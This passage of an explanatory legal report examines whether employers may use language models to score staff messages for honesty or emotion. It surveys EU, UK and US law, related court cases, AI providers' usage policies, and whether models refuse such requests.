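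The same court ruled in 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that someone affected by an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. An employer would struggle to explain a language model's score this way, because the model's written rationale may not describe how it reached the score.

### Private messages at work

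Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. He said in writing that he had used the account only for work. The company then produced 45 pages of transcripts, including messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life, and dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use.

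The transcripts showed that Bărbulescu's statement was false, but he still won. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6, in *Bărbulescu v Romania*, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. Those courts hadn't established whether the company had told him in advance the nature and extent of the monitoring, or that it might read the content of his messages. The Court added that an employer's rules can't reduce private social life at work to zero.

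The judgment lists what national courts should consider, including whether the employer gave a clear warning, how much it monitored, what its reasons were, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The list also includes the consequences for the employee and any safeguards. The honesty scorer does badly on most of these factors. It monitors the content of everyone's messages indefinitely, and the company has no specific suspicion to justify it. A clear warning would help the company, but wouldn't be enough by itself.

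Specific suspicion can make a large difference. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager found that stock worth thousands of euros was disappearing each month and hid cameras near the tills for ten days. The cameras recorded staff stealing. Nobody had told the staff about the hidden cameras, but the Court found no violation because the company had reasonable grounds to suspect serious misconduct and the surveillance was short and limited to the tills. By the same reasoning, an employer with evidence of a fraud would have a much better case for searching the relevant messages than for scoring everyone.

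### Works councils

The company could face its most immediate obstacle from a works council in Munich. Works councils are elected by employees and have legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes a veto. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs its works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council could therefore accept a filter for threats but refuse to let the company score honesty or use flags in appraisals.

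Dutch works councils have a similar right of consent. French ones have a right to consultation, which is weaker but can still stop a project. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's introduction of AI tools because the company had begun using them before the consultation was complete. Employees in the Dublin office probably have no comparable veto, so their employer could be running the same software there while still negotiating in Munich.

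### Stronger rules for platform workers

People who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, have clearer protection than office staff. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. It also forbids them from processing private conversations, including those with other workers and union representatives, and from using personal data to predict whether someone will exercise rights such as joining a union. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

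These bans cover text as well as biometric data. A delivery platform couldn't use a language model to read couriers' private chats and find out who was angry about pay. The directive doesn't bind a supermarket that employs its own drivers unless the supermarket also runs a labour platform. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

### Britain

The AI Act doesn't apply to an office in Manchester unless someone uses the model's output in the EU, for example if the HR team that acts on the scores is in Dublin. Britain has no equivalent law and doesn't specifically ban emotion recognition at work. Sentiment analysis, which is common in British call centres, would be illegal in the EU if it inferred agents' emotions from their voices, but in Britain its legality depends mainly on data protection law.

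Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, with some changes. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers. Under the guidance, employers should tell staff what they monitor and why, choose the least intrusive method that works, and carry out an impact assessment if the monitoring is likely to create a high risk. It doesn't ban any particular software, but the ICO has enforced the same principles. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, because the company hadn't shown why it couldn't use something simpler, such as ID cards.

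British rules on automated decisions are now looser than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. EU law generally forbids significant decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions, while British law now generally permits them as long as the employer tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or union membership, which often appears in staff chat. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so it would still count if a reviewer simply approved every low score.

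Employment law may protect the employee better. A British employer that dismisses someone for misconduct must genuinely believe they did it, have reasonable grounds for that belief, and have carried out a reasonable investigation. A low honesty score doesn't identify any misconduct, so it would be a very weak ground for dismissal. Employees currently need two years' service to bring most unfair dismissal claims, but this is due to fall to six months in January 2027.

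Discrimination law in Britain and the EU applies from the first day of employment. If the model gave lower scores to people who learned English as adults, an employee from that group could claim indirect discrimination, and the company would have to justify using the scores. The employee would first need evidence of the difference in scores, which is hard to get without seeing colleagues' results.

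### Does text fall through a gap?

The Act's ban on emotion recognition excludes text, which is hard to defend given the Act's own reasons for the ban. The preamble cites the limited reliability of emotion recognition, its poor performance across different people and situations, and the imbalance of power at work. All three problems also affect a model that infers honesty or attitude from chat. Misjudging an honest employee's wording may harm them as much as misjudging their voice.

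Defenders of the present law can reply that data protection rules already cover text, and they have a good precedent. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse recordings of customer service calls, including the emotions of customers and staff. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that this broke the GDPR, fined the bank 250 million forints and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position. It treated the information as ordinary personal data, without formally classifying it as biometric. Its reasoning does not depend on the data being voice recordings, so another authority could apply it to written messages.

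A ban would protect employees better than current law, though the reply is correct that honesty scoring is already regulated. Under the GDPR, the employer is the first to judge whether its interests outweigh its employees' rights, and a regulator might not examine that judgment until someone complains. Employees can't complain if they don't know that a model is scoring them. If the law clearly banned honesty scoring, the company's lawyers would probably reject the project at the first meeting.

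The European Parliament has asked for a new directive that would prohibit employers from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological states and their private communications, much as the Platform Work Directive already does for platforms. The version described in Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management* would also give workers a right to an explanation of decisions that an algorithm substantially influenced.

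The Commission's response in March 2026 didn't commit it to any specific law, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. In July it opened a second consultation of employers and unions on a Quality Jobs Act that could protect employees from "excessive monitoring", and it planned to propose the law in the last quarter of 2026. Angene (2026) wrote in August, in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, that it was not yet clear whether the proposal would cover all the areas under discussion. Even Parliament's wording might not cover every honesty score, since a company could argue that honesty is a character trait and not a psychological state. The ban on processing private communications would be harder to avoid, because a model has to process a message to judge its writer.

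## What does United States law allow?

If the company that scores its staff chat for honesty in Dublin, Munich and Manchester ran the same software in a new Chicago office, American law would give it much more freedom. No federal statute deals specifically with software that judges employees' messages. Private employers can usually read whatever staff write on company systems, and most can dismiss people without a good reason. An employee dismissed over a score of 35 would therefore have to find a more specific law that the company had broken.

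### Is an honesty score a lie detector test?

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 is the most obvious law that might restrict using language models to judge employees' honesty. It forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest that an employee or job applicant take a lie detector test. They also can't use the results of a test, or punish anyone for refusing or failing one. Federal, state and local governments are exempt, so the Act wouldn't restrict the scanning that Reuters' sources described at the EPA.

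The Labor Department's regulations define a lie detector as a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or "any other similar device" that someone uses to give a diagnostic opinion on a person's honesty. Whether a language model qualifies depends on what "similar" means.

An employee's lawyer would argue that the model has a similar purpose. The company's server is an electrical device, which the definition covers, and a score of 35 out of 100 is an opinion on someone's honesty. The statute's list also looks open-ended. The regulations define the term with the word "means", but the statutory text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Definitions* (2024) uses only "includes". Congress worried that employers would punish innocent people on unreliable evidence, and a model that screens everyone would wrongly accuse people for the same statistical reasons as a polygraph.

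The company's lawyer would reply that the devices on the list detect changes in the body, whereas the model analyzes only words. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things that resemble the earlier items. The regulations also exclude written and oral "honesty" tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", as well as handwriting analysis, which judges people from something they wrote. Finally, the Act restricts lie detector tests, and an employee hasn't taken a test in the ordinary sense when a model analyzes their old emails.

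The exclusion for honesty tests is a weaker argument than it looks, because an applicant who fills in a questionnaire about theft knows its purpose and can choose the answers, unlike an employee whose messages a model scores in secret. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges also don't have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Even so, the company would probably win, because the most natural reading of a device "similar" to a polygraph is one that also measures the body. No court seems to have decided whether a tool that analyzes text qualifies.

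Software that analyses voices is much riskier for an employer. The regulations treat any system that uses voice stress analysis as a lie detector, whether or not it gives an opinion on honesty. A call centre could break the Act by measuring stress in its agents' voices, even if it wasn't trying to detect lies. A system that works only from a transcript would probably fall outside both the Act and the EU's ban on emotion recognition.

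If a court decided that text software was a lie detector, employers couldn't use it even to investigate a theft. The Act allows tests in some investigations, but only with a polygraph.

### State lie-detector laws and the CVS case

States can be stricter than the federal Act. Minnesota's ban on testing employees' honesty applies only to tests that measure physiological changes. The statute's wording covers any test that purports to test an employee's honesty, which sounds broad enough to include a language model, but the state's Supreme Court narrowed the ban in 1981.

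Massachusetts law is more promising for employees because its definition of a lie detector test expressly includes a written examination used to detect deception or assess honesty. A model that judged an applicant's written answers could fit that definition. Whether scanning old emails would fit is less clear, because the employee hasn't taken an examination.

Massachusetts employers must also give job applicants written notice that lie detector tests are unlawful. An employer that does not can owe at least $500 per violation, three times any lost wages or benefits, and the applicant's legal fees, according to Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice*.

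Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS under this law. He had applied for a supply chain job in January 2021 and recorded video answers to questions, including one about integrity, as New England Biz Law Update (2024) reports. CVS didn't hire him. He later alleged that HireVue, which provided the video interviews, had used AI to analyse applicants' facial expressions, eye contact and voices. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Using New Technology to Vet Job Applicants*, he also alleged that HireVue had claimed it could help with "lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". Baker stated in his *Second Amended Complaint* that he wouldn't have taken part if CVS had told him the interview was a lie detector test.

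CVS asked the court to dismiss the claim about the missing notice, arguing that Baker had suffered no concrete harm and that applicants had no right to sue over a notice. In *Baker v. CVS Health Corp* (2024), Judge Patti Saris of the federal district court rejected both arguments and let the claim proceed. She accepted that the notice could have made Baker view the interview more critically, even though the notice wouldn't have identified HireVue as a lie detector. Her ruling didn't establish that HireVue was a lie detector.

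The parties reached a tentative settlement that July, according to HR Dive, so the court never decided that question. Within two months, Baker's law firm had filed two more proposed class actions against retailers over missing notices, as Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) recounts. The case therefore gives employers good reason to add the notice to their application forms, but little guidance on AI that rates honesty.

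### Reading messages and dismissing people

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally forbids people to intercept others' communications or break into stored ones, but its exceptions favour employers. A company can intercept messages if the sender or a recipient has consented, and most companies get that consent through a policy that staff accept when they join. A company that runs its own email service can also search the messages stored on it.

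State privacy law has often been just as favourable to employers. The food company Pillsbury fired Michael Smyth, a manager, over angry emails to his supervisor. He said the company had repeatedly assured staff that it would keep emails confidential and wouldn't use them as grounds for dismissal. In 1996 a federal court in Pennsylvania still dismissed his case, because it thought he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages he had chosen to send on the company's system. Bogdan Bărbulescu, by contrast, won his case at the European Court of Human Rights even though he had broken a rule against personal messages.

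Employers have less freedom outside their own systems. In 2009 a New Jersey jury found against a restaurant company whose managers had used an employee's password to get into a private MySpace group where staff complained about work. The following year, the state's Supreme Court protected emails that an employee, Marina Stengart, had sent her lawyer from a personal Yahoo account, even though she sent them on a company laptop. Several states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it. The Constitution also limits searches by public employers and usually stops them from dismissing ordinary staff for their political views.

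Most private-sector employees work "at will", which means that their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including a mistaken one. A company could dismiss someone for an honesty score of 35 and owe them nothing, even if it later learned that everything they had written was true. A British employer would usually have to investigate first. In the United States, similar protection usually comes from a union contract that requires "just cause", though Montana law requires most employers to have good cause once an employee's probationary period is over.

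### When staff discuss their working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. One person's message can qualify if they are speaking for colleagues or trying to get them to act. Suppose someone writes in a staff chat:

> Has anyone else's overtime gone missing? I want us to raise it on Monday.

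A model might flag this as hostile to management, but the company can't lawfully punish the writer for it. The billing clerk who suspected that customers were paying twice probably wouldn't get the same protection, since that message was about customers' money, not the staff's working conditions. The Act also excludes supervisors and government employees.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act, and messages can be central to its cases. One recent dispute involved an employee who made and shared a spreadsheet of colleagues' salaries, and three others who discussed it in online chats. A federal appeals court upheld the Board's finding that the employer had unlawfully fired the employee who made the spreadsheet (NLRB, 2026).

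An employer can also break the Act by spying on protected activity, or by giving employees reason to believe that it is spying. A manager who says "I know what you've all been saying about the union" may create an unlawful impression of surveillance, even if the manager is only guessing. But an employer is allowed to observe what employees do openly, and a security system that happens to record a conversation about pay isn't automatically unlawful. A company would face much greater legal risk if it started using a model because of a union campaign, or prompted the model to find the organisers.

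The Board still enforces these rules. On 2 July 2026 it held Amazon responsible for a contracted security guard on Staten Island who had watched an employee's union activities and confiscated leaflets. It also found that a second guard had created an impression of surveillance (NLRB, 2026). Board members can disagree about what breaks the rules, though. In an April case, the Board dismissed an allegation of surveillance, but one of its three members would have found an unlawful impression of surveillance (NLRB, 2026).

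In a 2022 memo, Jennifer Abruzzo, the Board's general counsel under President Biden, proposed stronger rules for electronic monitoring. She accepted that employers could have "legitimate business reasons" for it but wanted those reasons balanced against employees' rights, Legal Dive reported. Under her proposal, the Board would presume that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity. The employer could try to rebut that presumption, as Venable's *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos* (2025) also notes.

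The Board never adopted the proposal. William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew the memo in February 2025 along with many others. He blamed a backlog of cases that was "no longer sustainable", according to the NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*. A general counsel decides which cases to pursue, but only the Board can change its precedents, so the withdrawal left the ban on spying in place.

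The rules an employer asks a model to enforce can also be unlawful. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* explains that under the Board's 2023 *Stericycle* decision, a workplace rule is presumptively unlawful if an employee who depends on the job could reasonably read it as discouraging protected activity. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it serves an important interest and that a narrower rule wouldn't serve that interest. A ban on threats would probably pass this test, but a ban on "disrespectful communication" might not.

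That test may not last. *NLRB Memo Signals Shift in Workplace Rule Enforcement* (Teachout, 2026) reports that Crystal Carey, the current general counsel, told regional offices in March 2026 to pursue fewer cases based solely on a rule's possible chilling effect. She also wants the Board to reconsider several Biden-era precedents, and Republicans have had a 3–1 majority on it since August, according to Jackson Lewis. CDF Labor Law (2026) advises employers to keep following existing precedents until the Board overturns them.

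The Board's new majority has already changed the law on abusive language. For years, the Board gave employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, such as adding "because our lying, useless managers won't fix it" to the message about overtime. On 23 September 2026, it dropped the tests that provided this leeway, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

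The decision probably brings back a test that the NLRB (2020) adopted under the first Trump administration. Under that test, an employer can win by showing that it would have disciplined the person for the abuse whatever they were talking about. The test's return isn't certain because the Board relied on procedural findings that leave its own view unclear, according to Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions*.

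A model's logs could be important evidence under the 2020 test. If the company punished everyone who called a colleague "useless", the logs would support its defence. They would weaken it if the model had flagged 40 such messages and the company had acted only on the one about overtime.

### When someone reports wrongdoing

The United States has many whistleblower laws, each covering particular subjects or employers, but no general federal law that protects employees of private companies. The crane technician who reported a failed safety device could seek protection under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, but would have to file a complaint with the government within 30 days of any retaliation.

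The billing clerk's legal protection depends on the employer and on who received the message. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people at publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be certain kinds of fraud, including fraud committed by mail or electronic communication. They can report it to a supervisor or to someone in the company with the power to investigate. A clerk who only asked a colleague "Does this look right to you?" probably wouldn't be protected, although asking a colleague is sensible before accusing anyone.

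In 2024 the Supreme Court made Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims easier to win. Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, said he lost his job after reporting pressure to skew his research. In *Murray v. UBS Securities*, the Court ruled unanimously that a whistleblower must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer intended to retaliate. The employer can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

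This could help an employee who was dismissed because their fraud report got a low honesty score. The report would arguably have contributed to the dismissal even if nobody meant to retaliate. But the employee would also have to show that the company knew or suspected they had made a report, and an HR officer who saw only the score could deny knowing about it.

### When the errors fall on one group

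If a model wrongly flags second-language writers more often than other writers, dismissing people based on its scores could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, national origin, sex and religion. The employees wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Under the disparate impact doctrine, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1971, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately burdens a protected group and isn't necessary for the job.

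Suppose a company dismisses everyone who scores below 40, and 20 of its 1,000 American-born employees (2%) and 20 of its 250 immigrants (8%) lose their jobs. The immigrants are four times as likely to be dismissed. Under a 1978 rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a group's success rate as suspicious if it is below four-fifths of the best group's rate. Here, 92% of the immigrants and 98% of the others keep their jobs, a ratio of about 94%, so the company passes easily. But a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, and courts also consider that kind of evidence.

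The company would then have to show that the scores were job-related and necessary. That would be difficult if the model judged honesty only slightly better than guessing, even though honesty matters in almost any job. If the company succeeded, the employees could still win by showing that it had refused to use a less discriminatory method that worked as well, such as checking claims against records.

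The company couldn't simply give each group its own threshold to solve the problem. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment-related tests by race, sex, religion or national origin. The company could argue that scanning emails isn't a "test", but few lawyers would recommend relying on that argument.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has dropped cases it had brought on behalf of some workers, according to *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). Employees can still sue on their own, and several states have their own bans on disparate impact discrimination.

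Disability law can help someone who has no statistics about a group. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits job standards that screen out a person because of a disability, unless the standards are job-related and necessary. An autistic employee could therefore challenge a model's flag for "obstructive" replies that were only literal. They could also ask for a reasonable accommodation, such as review by someone who knows how they write, but they would have to know that the model exists.

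The same Act limits medical examinations of current employees. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that Rent-A-Center had given employees a medical examination when it used a personality questionnaire designed partly to detect mental illness. By the same reasoning, a company could violate the Act by prompting a model to find staff who seem depressed or unstable, even if it called the result an attitude score.

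Vendors may also be liable. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 employers using its system had rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

Discrimination law also gives employers a reason to look for abuse. An employer is generally liable for harassment between colleagues if it knew or should have known about it and failed to act. If a model flags a series of racist messages and nobody opens the alert for six months, the victim's lawyer can use that alert against the company.

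### The lawsuit against Meta

Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in July 2026, alleging that its software penalised them for taking protected leave. Their complaint describes a "constellation" of AI systems, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). They say these included an internal chatbot called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own communications, and scores based partly on messages and email. The systems allegedly kept scoring people on leave, so someone recovering from childbirth could look unproductive. The plaintiffs argue that this disadvantaged women more, who take more leave for pregnancy and caring.

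Meta denies this. HR director Linh Doan said in a court declaration that business leaders had chosen whom to lay off using criteria such as past performance ratings, location and skills (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). Doan added that AI made none of the decisions and that leave and disability played no part.

Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs in July because the plaintiffs hadn't shown they were likely to win, and because money could later make up for most of the harm, such as lost pay and health coverage. He was more concerned about four plaintiffs with work visas, who might have to leave the country if they couldn't find a new sponsor within 60 days.

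In August the judge indicated that the plaintiffs were unlikely to get a longer injunction either, and that their claims were probably better suited to arbitration (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). An arbitrator could consider their request for an independent audit of the layoffs.

The case shows how hard it is for employees to prove what software did. Orrick observed that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened", a problem discussed in BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees' lawsuit* (2026). Like most US workers, they had also signed agreements to take disputes to arbitration, which is confidential. Christine Webber, a civil rights lawyer, told the reporters that an employee who proved in arbitration that a system was discriminatory could not share that with colleagues. Arbitration is a poor way to find out whether a model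 treats thousands of people unequally, though employers say it is faster and cheaper than court, which may be true for a dispute about one person's overtime.

### State rules on AI and monitoring

Illinois has one of the clearest state laws. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to its Human Rights Act (HB 3773) has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI in these decisions. The Chicago office would therefore have to tell employees if it used AI honesty scores in discipline, but the law doesn't require the scores to be accurate.

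In California, civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Those records could help an employee prove what a model did. From 1 January 2027, separate privacy regulations will require many larger businesses to give notice of automated employment decisions and, in some cases, to let people opt out. These privacy rules cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, so a company can avoid them if a human reviewer understands the model's score, considers other information and has the power to reject the score.

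California's legislature tried to go further with SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling its requirements too broad. Its sponsor, Jerry McNerney, introduced a revised version, SB 947, in 2026, so employers should check whether that bill has become law before relying on the veto.

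Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in 2024, but postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 lawmakers replaced it with a narrower law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, which focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge bad ones.

Since May 2022, New York State has required private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email, phone calls or internet use. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. New York City requires an independent bias audit of some automated tools, but only for hiring and promotion, so an employer could use an unaudited model to decide whom to dismiss. Broader state bills on workplace surveillance and automated decisions had not passed by the end of 2025.

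President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, so employers still have to follow them unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

The table assumes a private employer, messages on its own systems, and staff who work at will.

| Use of the model | Is it usually lawful? | What is most likely to make it unlawful |
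|---|---|---|
| Screening everyone's messages | Yes | Missing notice in states such as New York; targeting union activity; searching for illness; analysing stress in voices |
| Investigating one complaint | Yes, and harassment law may require an investigation | Breaking into personal accounts; retaliating against the person who complained |
| Dismissing someone on a score | Often | Unequal effects by race, sex or national origin; disability; punishing whistleblowing or protected concerted activity; missing notice in Illinois |

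## Should a language model refuse to judge an employee's character?

An American employer can often legally dismiss someone over an honesty score, but it may break its contract with the company that supplies the model. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish binding usage policies for their customers, and several of these policies restrict scoring people. A model could also refuse to judge an employee, but it is less clear whether it should, because refusing could hinder an employee trying to document harassment as well as a vindictive manager.

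### What the providers forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, forbids customers from using its Claude models to score or rate people on "their trustworthiness or social behavior without notification or their consent". An honesty score rates trustworthiness, and a cooperativeness score rates social behaviour. The policy also forbids tracking someone without consent by monitoring their communications, including messages the employer collected earlier. Another rule bans systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the EU's ban, this one isn't limited to biometric data, so on its face it covers guessing from an email that the writer is angry.

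OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are stricter about scoring. They ban "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior" or personal traits, with no exception for people who know about it or consent to it. They also ban inferring someone's emotions at work, again with medical and safety exceptions. Finally, they ban predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on their traits or on profiling. A tool that guessed from staff chat which employees were likely to steal could break this last rule.

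Read literally, OpenAI's ban on evaluating people would cover a lot of ordinary management. A manager who asks ChatGPT to help with a performance review that mentions teamwork is evaluating someone's social behaviour. OpenAI probably doesn't mean that, since its examples are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. Its help page *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* describes the EU's narrower ban on social scoring but doesn't define the terms of the usage policy. A customer outside the EU therefore can't be sure that the narrower version applies.

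Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the least specific of the four. It forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent but doesn't mention trust scores or emotions. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services bans social scoring and "predictive profiling" that would lead to unfair or unfavourable treatment. An employer could break this rule by investigating everyone with a low score, but perhaps not by producing scores it never uses. The code also bans inferring emotions from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Its examples are faces and speech patterns, so this ban may not cover written messages.

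| Provider | Scoring staff for honesty | Inferring emotions from messages | Employment decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Forbidden without notice or consent | Forbidden, with medical and safety exceptions | A qualified person must review the recommendation, and the employer must disclose the use of AI |
| OpenAI | Apparently forbidden | Forbidden at work, with medical and safety exceptions | A human must review high-stakes actions |
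| Microsoft (April 2025) | Forbidden if it leads to unfavourable treatment | Possibly allowed | Require appropriate human oversight |
| Google | No specific rule, but monitoring requires consent | No specific rule | Automated decisions that harm someone's rights require human supervision |

### Is it enough to tell the staff?

Anthropic's phrase "without notification or their consent" is ambiguous. On the more natural reading, a customer breaks the rule only if it neither tells people nor gets their agreement, so a company could start scoring its staff after announcing it in one email. On the stricter reading, the company must do both, so an employer with 5,000 staff would need consent from each of them.

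Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from scoring people on trustworthiness or social behaviour, whether or not those people knew or agreed. The current rule covers all users, not only businesses, but it has a possible loophole for employers that the 2023 version lacked.

The employer would still have to comply with the rule on tracking, which requires consent rather than just notice. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German product teams, concludes that features analysing individual employees' communications need either consent or another proper legal basis, while aggregated analysis is unproblematic. This is sensible, although the rule in Anthropic's policy mentions only consent. The policy also doesn't define consent. An employer might rely on a clause in the employment contract, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely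 refuse consent.

It's also unclear what counts as a score or rating. A number from 0 to 100 certainly does, and a label such as "low trust" almost certainly does. If the model instead writes that someone "comes across as evasive", the employer could argue that this isn't a rating, though it may harm the employee just as much.

### Human review and the business exemption

Anthropic has separate requirements for recommendations it considers high-risk. In employment, these recommendations include those about "evaluating a worker's performance or behavior", hiring, promotion, pay, discipline and dismissal. Before the employer acts on such a recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must meaningfully review it. The employer must also tell the employee clearly that AI helped produce it.

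In 2025 an employer could have argued that these requirements didn't apply to internal decisions about staff, because Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) applied them when a model's outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". The current policy has no such exemption and applies the requirements to every user who relies on Anthropic's models for a high-risk recommendation.

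Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and according to Cornelißen, the company regards the duties as unchanged. The duties of review and disclosure are the same, but the limit on who owes them is gone, so an employer that relied on the old exemption may no longer be exempt.

The requirements also don't apply to internal research, summaries or analysis that isn't the final recommendation, and this exclusion may matter more. Suppose a model summarises a year of an employee's messages as "frequently evasive", and a manager reads the summary and dismisses the employee. The employer could say that the manager made the recommendation and the model only supplied analysis, even if the manager read nothing else.

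It is also hard to think of anyone qualified to review an honesty score. Anthropic requires the reviewer to have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, but police officers and other professionals are little better than anyone else at recognising lies. A reviewer with the relevant records could check a particular claim, but that is a different task from reviewing an honesty score.

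OpenAI requires human review before a customer automates a high-stakes action in employment. It also bans classifying people by their traits, and human review doesn't lift that ban, so an employer can't make an honesty score acceptable by having someone in HR approve it.

### How much do the providers enforce?

Anthropic monitors use of its models and can warn, restrict or cut off a customer. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the company can now act if it merely suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 policy let it act if it learned of one. OpenAI also monitors use, and customers can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

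There seems to be no public example of a provider cutting off an employer for scoring its staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new and says they aren't typical, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary company misuses Claude to read staff email.

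Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found that the developers rarely disclose how they enforce them. Only seven policies explicitly prohibited surveillance. Twelve developers let others download their main models. An employer that runs one of these models on its own computers may have agreed to a licence, but the developer can't see how the employer uses the model.

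Providers can also waive their own rules. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners, and Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with government customers, which could affect public employees. Even without a waiver, an employee has little chance of enforcing the rules, because they usually aren't a party to the contract and may not know which model their employer uses.

### What the behaviour documents cover

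Developers also publish documents describing how the models themselves should behave. These matter to a manager using a chatbot because the model can immediately refuse a single improper request that the provider may not notice.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under it, Claude should take account of people who aren't giving it instructions, which would include a colleague whose messages a manager has pasted in. Claude should weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance against the user's needs, among other considerations. The constitution mostly relies on the model's judgment instead of fixed rules, so it doesn't settle what Claude should do when someone asks whether a colleague is honest.

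OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits OpenAI to protecting people's privacy and not allowing mass surveillance or "targeted or scaled exclusion". If a company used a model to pick out and remove hundreds of supposedly dishonest employees, that might count as such exclusion, though OpenAI may have had political repression in mind.

The privacy rules in OpenAI's Model Spec offer less protection than one might expect against a manager who already has an employee's messages. According to the blogger thezvi's list of the rules in an early 2025 version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model can transform sensitive personal data, for example by summarising it. That makes sense, since a summary gives the manager no new private facts. But if the model wrongly calls the employee a liar, the harm comes from the false accusation, which a rule about disclosing private information does little to prevent.

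### Do models refuse in practice?

No published test seems to measure how often models refuse to judge a colleague's honesty or attitude. Experiments on lie detection suggest that models usually comply. Markowitz and Levine analysed as many judgments as they would have had if none of their four models had refused. But those models were judging reviews, testimony and interviews for research, and they might respond differently to a request that names a colleague and mentions a disciplinary meeting.

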